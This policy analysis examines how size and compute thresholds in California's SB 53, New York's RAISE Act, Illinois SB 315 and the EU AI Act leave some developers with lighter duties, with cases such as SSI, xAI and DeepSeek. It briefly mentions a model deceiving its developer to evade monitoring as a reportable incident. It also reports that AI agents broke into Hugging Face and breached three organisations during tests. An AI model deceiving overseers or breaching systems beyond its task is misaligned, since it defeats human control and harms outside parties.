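Anthropic's growth shows how quickly a successful company can leave the lighter tier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that its annual revenue rate rose from almost nothing to about $100 million during 2023, to about $1 billion during 2024 and to nearly $10 billion during 2025. These are rates at the end of each year, while the laws count what a company actually earned over the calendar year. If growth was steady within the year, the conversion is:

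revenue for the year = (end rate − start rate) ÷ ln(end rate ÷ start rate)

This gives about $390 million for 2024, from ($1,000 million − $100 million) ÷ ln 10, and about $3.9 billion for 2025. Anthropic's revenue would therefore have been below $500 million in 2024 and above it in 2025, so the company would have entered the upper tier on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect.

If the law had been in force earlier, Anthropic would have qualified for lighter treatment through 2025, but this would have mattered only once it began training a frontier model. Epoch AI's speculative estimate suggests that Anthropic's first was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. If that is right and training began around the start of that year, Anthropic would have avoided the heavier duties for about a year. OpenAI would have gained nothing, because its sales were already in the billions of dollars before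 it had any model that public estimates place above the frontier threshold.

Companies that grow more slowly stay exempt for longer. The table is for a hypothetical developer that earns $25 million in the calendar year it starts training its first frontier model and whose revenue then grows at a constant rate.

| Revenue growth each year | First year above $500 million | Calendar years in the lighter tier |
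|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Year 3 ($2.5 billion) | 3 |
| Fivefold | Year 3 ($625 million) | 3 |
| Threefold | Year 4 ($675 million) | 4 |
| Double | Year 6 ($800 million) | 6 |
| 50 percent | Year 9 ($641 million) | 9 |

A company that grows fivefold a year is exempt for three years, the same as one that grows tenfold, because the laws use the preceding year's figures. If compliance costs $2.5 million a year, including an audit, the exemption saves each company $7.5 million in total. The company that grows 50 percent a year is exempt for nine years and saves $22.5 million.

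The carve-out therefore gives a successful challenger a grace period of a few years, during which the challenger saves less than a tenth of the cost of one $100 million training run. The saving matters more in the first year, when $2.5 million would be a tenth of the developer's revenue. But most developers at that stage pay their bills with investors' money, so revenue is a poor guide to what they can afford.

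### The arguments over sparing challengers

Venture investors are concerned about more than the price of an audit. Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed SB 1047 and campaigns for start-ups under the label "Little Tech", argues that the largest companies have the most influence over how legislators write the rules. It also argues that a start-up has to pay for lawyers with money that would have gone to engineers, so it may run out of money before its next funding round.

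In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed, and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. If so, the law added little to these companies' costs, while a newcomer without a safety team would have to build one.

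The same letter contains a reason to be wary of exemptions. Anthropic warned that without the law, laboratories might scale back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete, and it welcomed a "level playing field". The field isn't level between a developer with $600 million in revenue and a competitor with $400 million, because only the larger company can be fined for breaking its own framework. The difference in cost is too small to decide which of them wins, but a framework might also require a developer to delay a release for more testing, and in a close race that delay could matter far more than an audit fee.

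Investors can also point to the stock market's response to Sarbanes-Oxley. Small companies' shares rose when the Commission announced extensions to the compliance deadline, according to work that Gao and colleagues cite, and Iliev found that compliance reduced the value of small companies. Shareholders evidently valued the exemption. But the companies given extra time were very different from a start-up that can pay for a $100 million training run. The typical one had sales of about $40 million a year, so a single such run would have cost it two and a half years of sales.

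The opposite view, that compliance this cheap needs no carve-out, rests on that difference. A laboratory that can afford $100 million for computing can afford another $1 million for a framework, and investors who have just financed the run are unlikely to abandon it over 1 percent. This argument is strong for California's duties but somewhat weaker for a yearly audit, especially in the first years, when auditors may be scarce and a small laboratory's few safety specialists would have to spend weeks answering their questions. Delaying the first audit, or requiring only a simpler form of audit, would solve much of that problem while still requiring the company to have a framework.

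There is also a political case for the carve-out. *More on SB 53* attributes it to coalition-building by Wiener rather than to any principle about risk. Sparing start-ups gives their investors less reason to fight the bill, and opponents can no longer claim that it will crush tiny companies. If the alternative is another veto, a law that covers five to eight companies protects the public better than no law.

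The evidence that California needed such a high threshold is mixed. SB 53 passed an Assembly committee 10–0 when the threshold was $100 million. After the September amendments raised it to $500 million, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, though it cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Three other business groups still wanted changes. The higher threshold may have mattered more to Newsom, but the committee vote doesn't show whether it did.

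## Laboratories with billions in capital and little revenue

Some AI laboratories sell almost nothing but have billions of dollars from investors. They can pay for a frontier training run years before they have a product, yet they count as small under the state laws. The growth calculations for Anthropic were based on a company that starts selling early, but some of these laboratories are in no hurry to do so.

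### What is known about three of them

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. The company still had no product when Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, as Dina reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion in total. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, citing The Information, reported that SSI had raised just over $3 billion before the Nvidia deal and that Nvidia invested several billion. The two accounts agree if Nvidia invested about $4 billion.

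SSI has not disclosed its training compute, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has exceeded 10^26 operations, the level above which it would have basic duties under the state laws rather than none. If SSI had spent $3 billion on research computing and put a tenth of it, the share Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI's final runs, into one final run, that run could have reached 2.2 × 10^26 operations at the 16-bit rate used earlier. But Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that Sutskever argues AI has left the "age of scaling" and progress now depends on new ideas, so he may have kept to smaller runs.

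The answer may soon change, because SSI expects the Nvidia deal to increase its computing capacity tenfold within 12 months. With that increase, a laboratory that could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in three months could perform 2 × 10^26 in the same time.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and the company raised about $2 billion that July. It has sold a fine-tuning service since October 2025 but does not appear to have published its revenue or training compute, so it is also unknown whether frontier AI laws cover it.

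Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, raised about $2 billion in October 2025 to build open models. Its revenue and compute are undisclosed too, but it spoke of training on tens of trillions of tokens, which allows a rough check:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

A training run on 30 trillion tokens passes 10^26 operations only if the model uses more than about 560 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from 2024, uses 37 billion. Reflection AI's first models probably fall below the threshold unless their design is very different.

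### xAI and the companies its owner controls

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's training run for Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which would cost roughly $640 million at the same rate. According to press reports, xAI told investors in late 2024 that its annualized revenue was about $100 million, so the training run would cost more than six years of revenue at that level. Investors had put about $12 billion into the company that year.

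If SB 53 had been in force when xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, revenue from 2024 would have determined xAI's tier. X and SpaceX were private companies, so the figures here come from press reports and outside estimates.

| Companies counted | Approximate revenue in 2024 | Tier under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI alone | Up to $0.1 billion | Basic duties |
| xAI and X | $2.6 billion | All duties |
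| xAI, X and SpaceX | $16 billion | All duties |

xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. The X merger put xAI's position beyond doubt, but it may not have changed it. SB 53 counts the revenue of companies under common control, and Elon Musk already controlled xAI, X and SpaceX separately. The SpaceX merger made no difference under the state laws because X's revenue was enough.

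Without X and SpaceX, xAI would probably have been in the lighter tier when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. xAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2025 was a little over $100 million, according to press reports, so it is unlikely to have earned $500 million that year by itself. If someone with no other large company had built Grok 3 with the same investors' money, that developer would have had only the basic duties, even though the model would have been just as capable.

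An acquisition can also move a laboratory into the upper tier mid-year. The California Legislature did not specify when a company must have become an affiliate for its revenue from the preceding year to count. On the natural reading, if a company with $3 billion in sales buys a frontier laboratory in June, the laboratory needs a published safety framework that day.

### Minority stakes and licensing deals

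Alphabet and Nvidia have invested in SSI, and each earns more than $500 million a day. If either controlled SSI, SSI would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model. Neither company seems to have disclosed the size of its stake. At SSI's last reported valuation of $32 billion, a $4 billion investment would buy about 11 percent of the company, or less if the valuation has risen.

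None of the three state laws defines control, so a court might borrow a definition from elsewhere. U.S. securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, a contract or other means. Banking law treats a 25 percent stake in voting shares as control. Under the securities definition, a cloud company with a small stake could control a laboratory if its contract let it decide which models to train. Supplying most of the laboratory's chips would not be enough by itself. Exame reports that SSI used Google's chips until it made its deal with Nvidia, which suggests that Alphabet's investment did not give Alphabet a veto over SSI's suppliers.

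A state may struggle to find out who controls a laboratory. New York and Illinois require only large private developers to name owners with stakes of 5 percent or more, but officials might need that information to determine whether a laboratory is large.

Big technology companies have also obtained a laboratory's models and staff without buying the laboratory. In March 2024 Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay Inflection AI about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired most of its employees. If Inflection had trained a frontier model and SB 53 had been in force, booking the whole fee as 2024 revenue would have made Inflection a large frontier developer in January 2025. By then it had lost most of the people who could have written its safety framework. A year later, without a similar payment, it would have returned to the lighter tier. Microsoft would have had no duties for the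 model, because a company that only licenses a frontier model is not a frontier developer.

Companies have reasons unrelated to AI safety law to choose a licence or minority stake over a takeover. Either is usually quicker and may attract less attention from competition authorities. In 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. A similar stake in a frontier laboratory would probably not make the investor and the laboratory affiliates, despite its size.

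### One laboratory under every law

The table shows how the laws and main proposals would apply to a hypothetical California laboratory with 60 employees and no controlling owner. It has raised $3 billion and spent $1.5 billion of it on AI development, including $1.2 billion last year. Its revenue was $20 million last year and $25 million over the past 36 months. It has trained one model using 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $278 million, and sells access to it in all three states and the EU. The last column assumes instead that only the laboratory's staff use the model, on computers in California.

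| Law or proposal | Duties | Maximum penalty | If the model stays internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | All, including a yearly audit and a ban on unreasonably risky releases | $28 million, then $83 million for later violations, in the most serious cases | Nearly the same |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | All, including a safety protocol and test records | $10 million, then $30 million | None |
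| SB 53 | Basic model report, incident reports, no false statements about risk, whistleblower protection | None under the act | The same without the model report |
| RAISE Act from 2027 | Basic model report, incident reports, no false statements about risk | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | None | As in California, if the act applies |
| EU AI Act | All duties for models with systemic risk | €15 million | None |
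| FRONTIER Act, July text | Model report, incident reports | $1 million per violation per day | Incident reports |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Covered, because yearly spending exceeds $1 billion | Based on worldwide revenue | Still covered |

This laboratory would also not have counted as a large frontier developer under the June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which required at least $500 million in revenue.

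Both spending-based results depend on the laboratory's exact spending and revenue. The laboratory already meets the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test, so the Act would place it in the large tier if its three-year revenue exceeded $50 million. Anthropic's proposal would not cover the laboratory if it had spent $900 million last year instead of $1.2 billion.

The laboratory might exceed that figure without selling anything more. It still has about $1.5 billion, which would earn $60 million a year in interest at 4 percent. The bill from the U.S. House of Representatives does not define "gross revenues". Company accounts usually show interest separately from revenue, but U.S. tax rules generally include it in gross receipts. If a court counted interest, investors' money could put the laboratory in the large tier within a year. In the states, where the threshold is $500 million a year, a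 laboratory would need $12.5 billion in the bank to reach it through interest alone.

Revenue is also a poor basis for fines on this kind of company. A fine of 3 percent of worldwide sales would be $600,000, about what the company spent every four hours last year. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million avoids this problem. If Congress adopted Anthropic's coverage test, it would need a similar fixed amount for laboratories covered because of their spending.

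### Models that never leave the laboratory

SSI said in 2025 that it would release no products until it had developed superintelligence, AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Globes' report suggests SSI may since have changed its plan. If it followed the original plan, the public would learn nothing from a law requiring a model report at release until SSI had built superintelligence.

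SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act all tie model reports to deployment, which means making a model available to a third party. They don't count access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The text of SB 315 that passed the Illinois Senate also excludes access for "researching" it.

SSI's deal with Nvidia shows how fine this distinction can be. Exame reports that Nvidia invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's secret research, and that the two companies will work together to improve Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia's engineers tested a frontier model before investing, the exception for evaluation would probably apply. If they later used the model to help design chips, SSI would probably count as having deployed it and would have to file a report.

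A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it, yet only large developers have to assess the risks from internal use and report them to the state.

A laboratory in the lighter tier must still report critical safety incidents, most of which involve deaths, injuries or other serious harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and does not occur in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The duty to report this deception is probably the most useful one for a laboratory that uses its model only internally. But California's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and SB 53 does not require a small laboratory to look for one.

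The FRONTIER Act's definition is better suited to internal use, because it includes any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is injured. Anyone who violated an emergency order suspending internal use would risk a fine of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful. But smaller laboratories don't have to register, so unless one reports an incident or an employee speaks up, the Secretary of Commerce may not know that there is a model to suspend.

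Location matters more when a company has no customers. The amended RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. SSI's offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so if its data centres are also outside New York, the Act would not apply to a model it used only internally. SB 53 would apply to a frontier model that SSI developed in Palo Alto. SB 315 has no general clause on location, but an Illinois court would probably require some connection with the state.

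The EU AI Act is the strictest of the enacted laws for small companies that sell a model, but it imposes almost no duties on those that don't. Its model duties apply to providers that put models on the EU market. Under Recital 97, a company's purely internal use of a model generally doesn't count as putting it on the market, provided the model isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

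Two earlier American bills went further by covering a developer's internal use of its models. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess a covered model before using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act counted internal use as deployment, with a similar exception. The states that adopted California's narrower definition gave up this protection, along with any test based on training costs.

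### Would a laboratory stay small on purpose?

A laboratory can fall into this gap in coverage without trying to exploit it. A company seems unlikely to raise $3 billion and then forgo revenue to avoid compliance work. On the earlier estimate, a framework and an audit cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.2 percent of the hypothetical laboratory's spending. SSI lacks revenue because of its research plan, which it chose before any of these laws existed.

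Secrecy might be a stronger motive for a laboratory. In 2025 SSI discouraged its roughly 20 employees from mentioning the company on their LinkedIn profiles, according to JNS, and made job candidates put their phones in a signal-blocking cage before interviews. Such a company might dislike publishing a safety framework or admitting an auditor much more than paying for them. It would still have to admit the auditor, though the laws let it redact trade secrets and restrict what the auditor takes away.

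The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold would be the easiest one to avoid. A laboratory with $48 million in sales over three years could postpone a $5 million contract to stay below $50 million. That would be a serious loss for an ordinary company, but $5 million is only about a day and a half of spending for a laboratory that spends $100 million of investors' money a month. A laboratory could also give its model away or accept computing from an investor in return for shares, neither of which would normally produce revenue. In any of these cases, outsiders would struggle to tell avoidance from an ordinary business decision.

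Such laboratories are few. Defenders of a revenue threshold can cite this in reply, but it also means that covering them would take little of a regulator's time. Adding three well-funded laboratories to the five to eight companies that Brookings counts in California's upper tier would increase the number by 38 to 60 percent, and all three could easily afford to comply.

Investors also watch these companies closely. Nvidia evidently saw more of SSI's work than any state agency has. Investors have good reason to insist that a company protect its weights, which may be its most valuable asset. They have less reason to pay for expensive tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, because if an attack killed thousands of people, they could lose their stake but most of the harm would fall on others. Nvidia also sells chips, so it gains when a laboratory scales up quickly. Investors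 don't have to tell the state what they find.

The last reply is that a successful laboratory will soon have enough revenue to join the upper tier. If SSI earned its first $500 million in 2027 and had trained a frontier model, it would become a large frontier developer under the state laws in January 2028, three and a half years after Sutskever founded it. This delay may not matter much for a company that sells each model as it goes along, because its early models are likely to be its weakest. But a laboratory that waits to sell anything until it has built something extraordinary would have only the basic duties when it most needed supervision.

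## Capable models trained below the compute and cost lines

A laboratory such as SSI can avoid the heavier duties because it sells little. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, has no duties under the three state laws because it trains capable models with far fewer than 10^26 operations. It also publishes the models' weights.

### What DeepSeek's models take to train

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. Its technical paper reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the frontier threshold. SB 1047 would have excluded V3 on cost as well as compute.

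The $5.6 million covered only chip rent for training the released model. It left out earlier research and experiments, salaries, and data. If the run took 10 to 23 percent of DeepSeek's research computing, the shares that Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI and MiniMax, that computing cost $24 million to $56 million in total, about 1 percent of what they estimate OpenAI spent in 2024.

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives enough detail to apply the formula used earlier for Reflection AI. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

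6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI's estimate is the same. The run costs about $13 million at the 16-bit rate used earlier. V4-Flash took about a quarter as much compute.

In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, which uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, yet the company says it beats V4-Pro on benchmarks. DeepSeek credits new methods in the main training run and more training afterwards. If the model trained on as many tokens as V4-Flash, its main run used roughly a third as much computing as V4-Pro's. In October the company released what it called a minor update. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reports that the update raised the model's top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, from 39.1 to 42.6.

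### Compute exempts it, not revenue

The table compares DeepSeek with Alibaba, a Chinese group that develops the Qwen models and has well over $100 billion in yearly revenue. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, took 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train. The table does not account for how hard it would be to enforce any of these laws against a company in China.

| Law or proposal | DeepSeek, with V4-Pro | Alibaba, with Qwen3-Max |
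|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered, because of compute and cost | The same |
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Not covered, because of compute | The same |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not covered, because of compute | The same |
| EU AI Act | General model duties, with relief for open models; full duties if the total exceeds 10^25 | Full duties, if the estimate is right |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Covered only if the total exceeds 10^25 and yearly AI spending exceeds $1 billion | Probably covered |

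The state laws treat the two companies alike, although Alibaba earns more than a hundred times as much as DeepSeek. Alibaba's revenue makes no difference until it begins a run of more than 10^26 operations, at which point it would become a large frontier developer.

The main training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro falls 3 percent short of the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, a gap that about $420,000 of further computing would close. Recital 111 of the AI Act says that the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. DeepSeek trained several specialist versions of the model after the main run, so the total probably exceeds the threshold. If so, the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and DeepSeek was required to notify the Commission.

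DeepSeek's revenue was small until recently. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* gives $70.7 million for the first seven months of 2026, which implies about $7 million for all of 2025. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that revenue later reached a rate of $1 billion a year. Both reports rely on unnamed people. Global Times' *What does DeepSeek's doubling annualized revenue mean for China’s AI commercialization?* attributes the jump partly to price rises of 2.3 to 4.5 times in mid-August.

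If DeepSeek earned $83 million a month from August, a rate of $1 billion a year, its 2026 revenue would be about $487 million, just short of SB 53's $500 million threshold. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, and SB 53 would count the fund's revenue as well, so DeepSeek could already be over the threshold.

The revenue test would start to matter if DeepSeek trained a model with ten times the computing used for V4-Pro. DeepSeek could afford to, since a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million and trend's *DeepSeek erhält 12 Mrd. Dollar für KI-Entwicklung* reports $12 billion in funding from investors including the battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent. Chips may be a tighter limit than money. The Straits Times reports that some experts blamed a five-hour outage in October on a lack of computing capacity.

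### How capability rises without counted compute

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its data show how loosely that score follows training compute.

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
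| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Six months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5, a model from a Beijing start-up, matched its performance within the margin of error using about 1/86 of the compute. Grok 4 would make its developer a frontier developer under SB 53, but Kimi K2.5 would not.

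Training after the main run explains part of this. In the main run, a model learns to predict text. Afterwards, the developer can give it problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek reported that the additional training that turned V3 into the first version of R1 cost $294,000. Between V3 and V3.2, DeepSeek's index score rose by 13 points while estimated compute rose by about a quarter. SB 53 counts this later training, but the training adds so little to total compute that a developer can make large gains without approaching 10^26 operations.

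A model can also do better by reasoning for longer, as o1 does, and the state laws don't count the computing this takes. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter used, so V4-Flash needs roughly 2.6 × 10^15 operations to reason for 100,000 tokens. Answering nearly a billion such questions would take as much computing as its main training run. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it reasons for longer, though it still does worse on factual knowledge and the hardest multi-step work.

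Distillation saves compute because the weaker model can imitate good answers that a stronger model has already found. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's attempts, which replaces much human work. DeepSeek distills among its own models. It trained separate V4 specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then had a single model write answers and used the specialists' predictions to correct it token by token. It is unclear from SB 53's wording whether the specialists' compute counts towards the final model's total. The compute behind another company's model almost certainly doesn't count, and New York has repealed the only test aimed at distilled models.

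### The dispute over copied models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

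The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes a September report in which Anthropic attributed more than 23 million further exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed customers' questions to Claude and presented the replies as their own. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* covers a later claim, from anonymous sources, that both companies relied heavily on OpenAI's flagship to train their newest models, including DeepSeek's October update. Nobody has published technical records that would confirm this claim.

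Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a normal technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Describing it as normal is more a defense of the practice than a denial. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, found researchers who saw no evidence for the claims about Kimi K3 and some who pointed to its technical innovations.

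Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Still, their accounts are detailed enough that the companies probably did collect answers on a large scale. It is much less certain how much this helped, especially for DeepSeek. If each of its 150,000 exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 1.5 billion tokens, or about 0.005 percent of the text that V4-Pro trained on. That is too little to replace the main training run, but it could be valuable afterwards, when a few thousand well-chosen examples can change how a model reasons.

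If followers depend on copying leading models, the companies that make those models can slow them by guarding the models better. Anthropic told reporters that early evidence showed new safeguards cutting the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent, according to IBTimes UK. If followers mostly rely on their own engineering, better safeguards won't help much, and a fixed compute threshold will miss more capable models every year.

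### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed model. For each day, it took the open model with the highest index score and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test was generous to open models, because one counted as matching the closed model if it scored higher in just 5 percent of repeated calculations on resampled benchmark data. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

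Even that may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also cautions that people testing open models privately often run them through outside hosting companies, which may make the models look worse than they are.

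*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

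DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did much worse on the networks. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with a small budget might care more about the lower price than about a few months' difference in skill.

AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking. They also don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April. The next test suggested that open models may take a while to do so. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart found Moonshot's newest model well behind frontier US models at developing exploits, though ahead of GLM-5.2. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in cyber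 capabilities at six to seven months.

### When a follower could match GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI reserves that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A comparable model trailing by four to seven months would arrive between 1 January and 1 April 2027. With a ten-month lag, the top of AISI's range for 2025, it would arrive on 1 July 2027.

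This calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The lag stays the same for a model that may be a larger jump than those AISI compared. If followers can't repeat the jump, they will arrive later.
- A follower that matches Astra on tests also matches it against real targets. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so good results there don't establish this.
- The clock starts on 1 September. OpenAI had said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, which would move every date forward by more than three weeks.
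- The follower's developer releases the model as soon as it is ready, and publishes the weights.

New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, the earliest date in this range. They would not apply if the follower needs fewer than 10^26 operations to train its model. DeepSeek's models have stayed far below that threshold, but a developer trying to catch up quickly might use much more. A developer below the threshold would have no duties under these laws, and one that crossed it with little revenue would have only the basic duties, without fines.

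### Small models built for biology

Newsom's claim that small specialised models can be dangerous applies best to biology. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, released Evo 2 with Nvidia and several universities. The model has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA instead of human language. By the usual formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which costs $3 million at the 16-bit rate.

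None of the American state laws covers Evo 2, because it was trained with about a forty-fifth of the computing they require and isn't a general-purpose model. The EU's model duties also apply only to general-purpose models, so the Commission could not use its power to designate models trained with less computing. A law can set a separate threshold for biology, as President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 used more than twenty times the biology threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

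These models are powerful, but it isn't clear how dangerous they are. In September 2025, researchers from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Such viruses don't infect people. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, though anyone with the open weights could try to add them by fine-tuning. Using the model to cause harm would still take considerable laboratory skill, so it would help a trained biologist far more than a novice.

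A size carve-out has little to do with this risk. The developers are often universities and non-profits with small budgets, and there is no larger company a few months ahead whose findings would warn the public. Giving these groups the duties of a frontier developer would burden much ordinary research. Checking orders at the companies that manufacture DNA may be more effective, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it.

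### Do the largest developers give enough warning?

Supporters of a high threshold can reply that the largest developers' general-purpose models reach dangerous abilities first. Those companies have to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries, so governments and defenders learn about these abilities before smaller developers can reproduce them. AISI likewise describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

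This reply is most convincing for software, where a company with early access to Astra can search its own code for flaws and fix them before an open model can exploit them. But even there, a published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

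A warning about a dangerous capability is less useful when there is nothing to patch. If a large developer announced that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, hospitals and vaccine makers could do little in seven months. The warning also wouldn't restrict what followers could release. OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra's full hacking abilities, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can't restrict access this way. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also reports that a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing frontier models' cyber risks did not cover open models.

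### What the incidents of 2026 show

The best-known AI safety incidents of 2026 came from large companies. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

Part of the explanation is probably real risk. These companies have the most capable models and run far more agents at once. OpenAI's test involved about 1,200 of them, which few small developers could afford. But the public hears about an incident only if someone notices it and discloses it:

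known incidents = tasks run × incidents per task × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose large companies have ten known incidents. Suppose also that smaller developers run a tenth as many risky tasks, are half as likely to notice an incident, and are half as likely to disclose one they notice. If their tasks are as dangerous as those of large companies, smaller developers should have an average of 0.25 known incidents, and the chance of having none is about 78 percent. If their tasks are three times as dangerous, that chance is still 47 percent. The lack of known incidents at smaller developers is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

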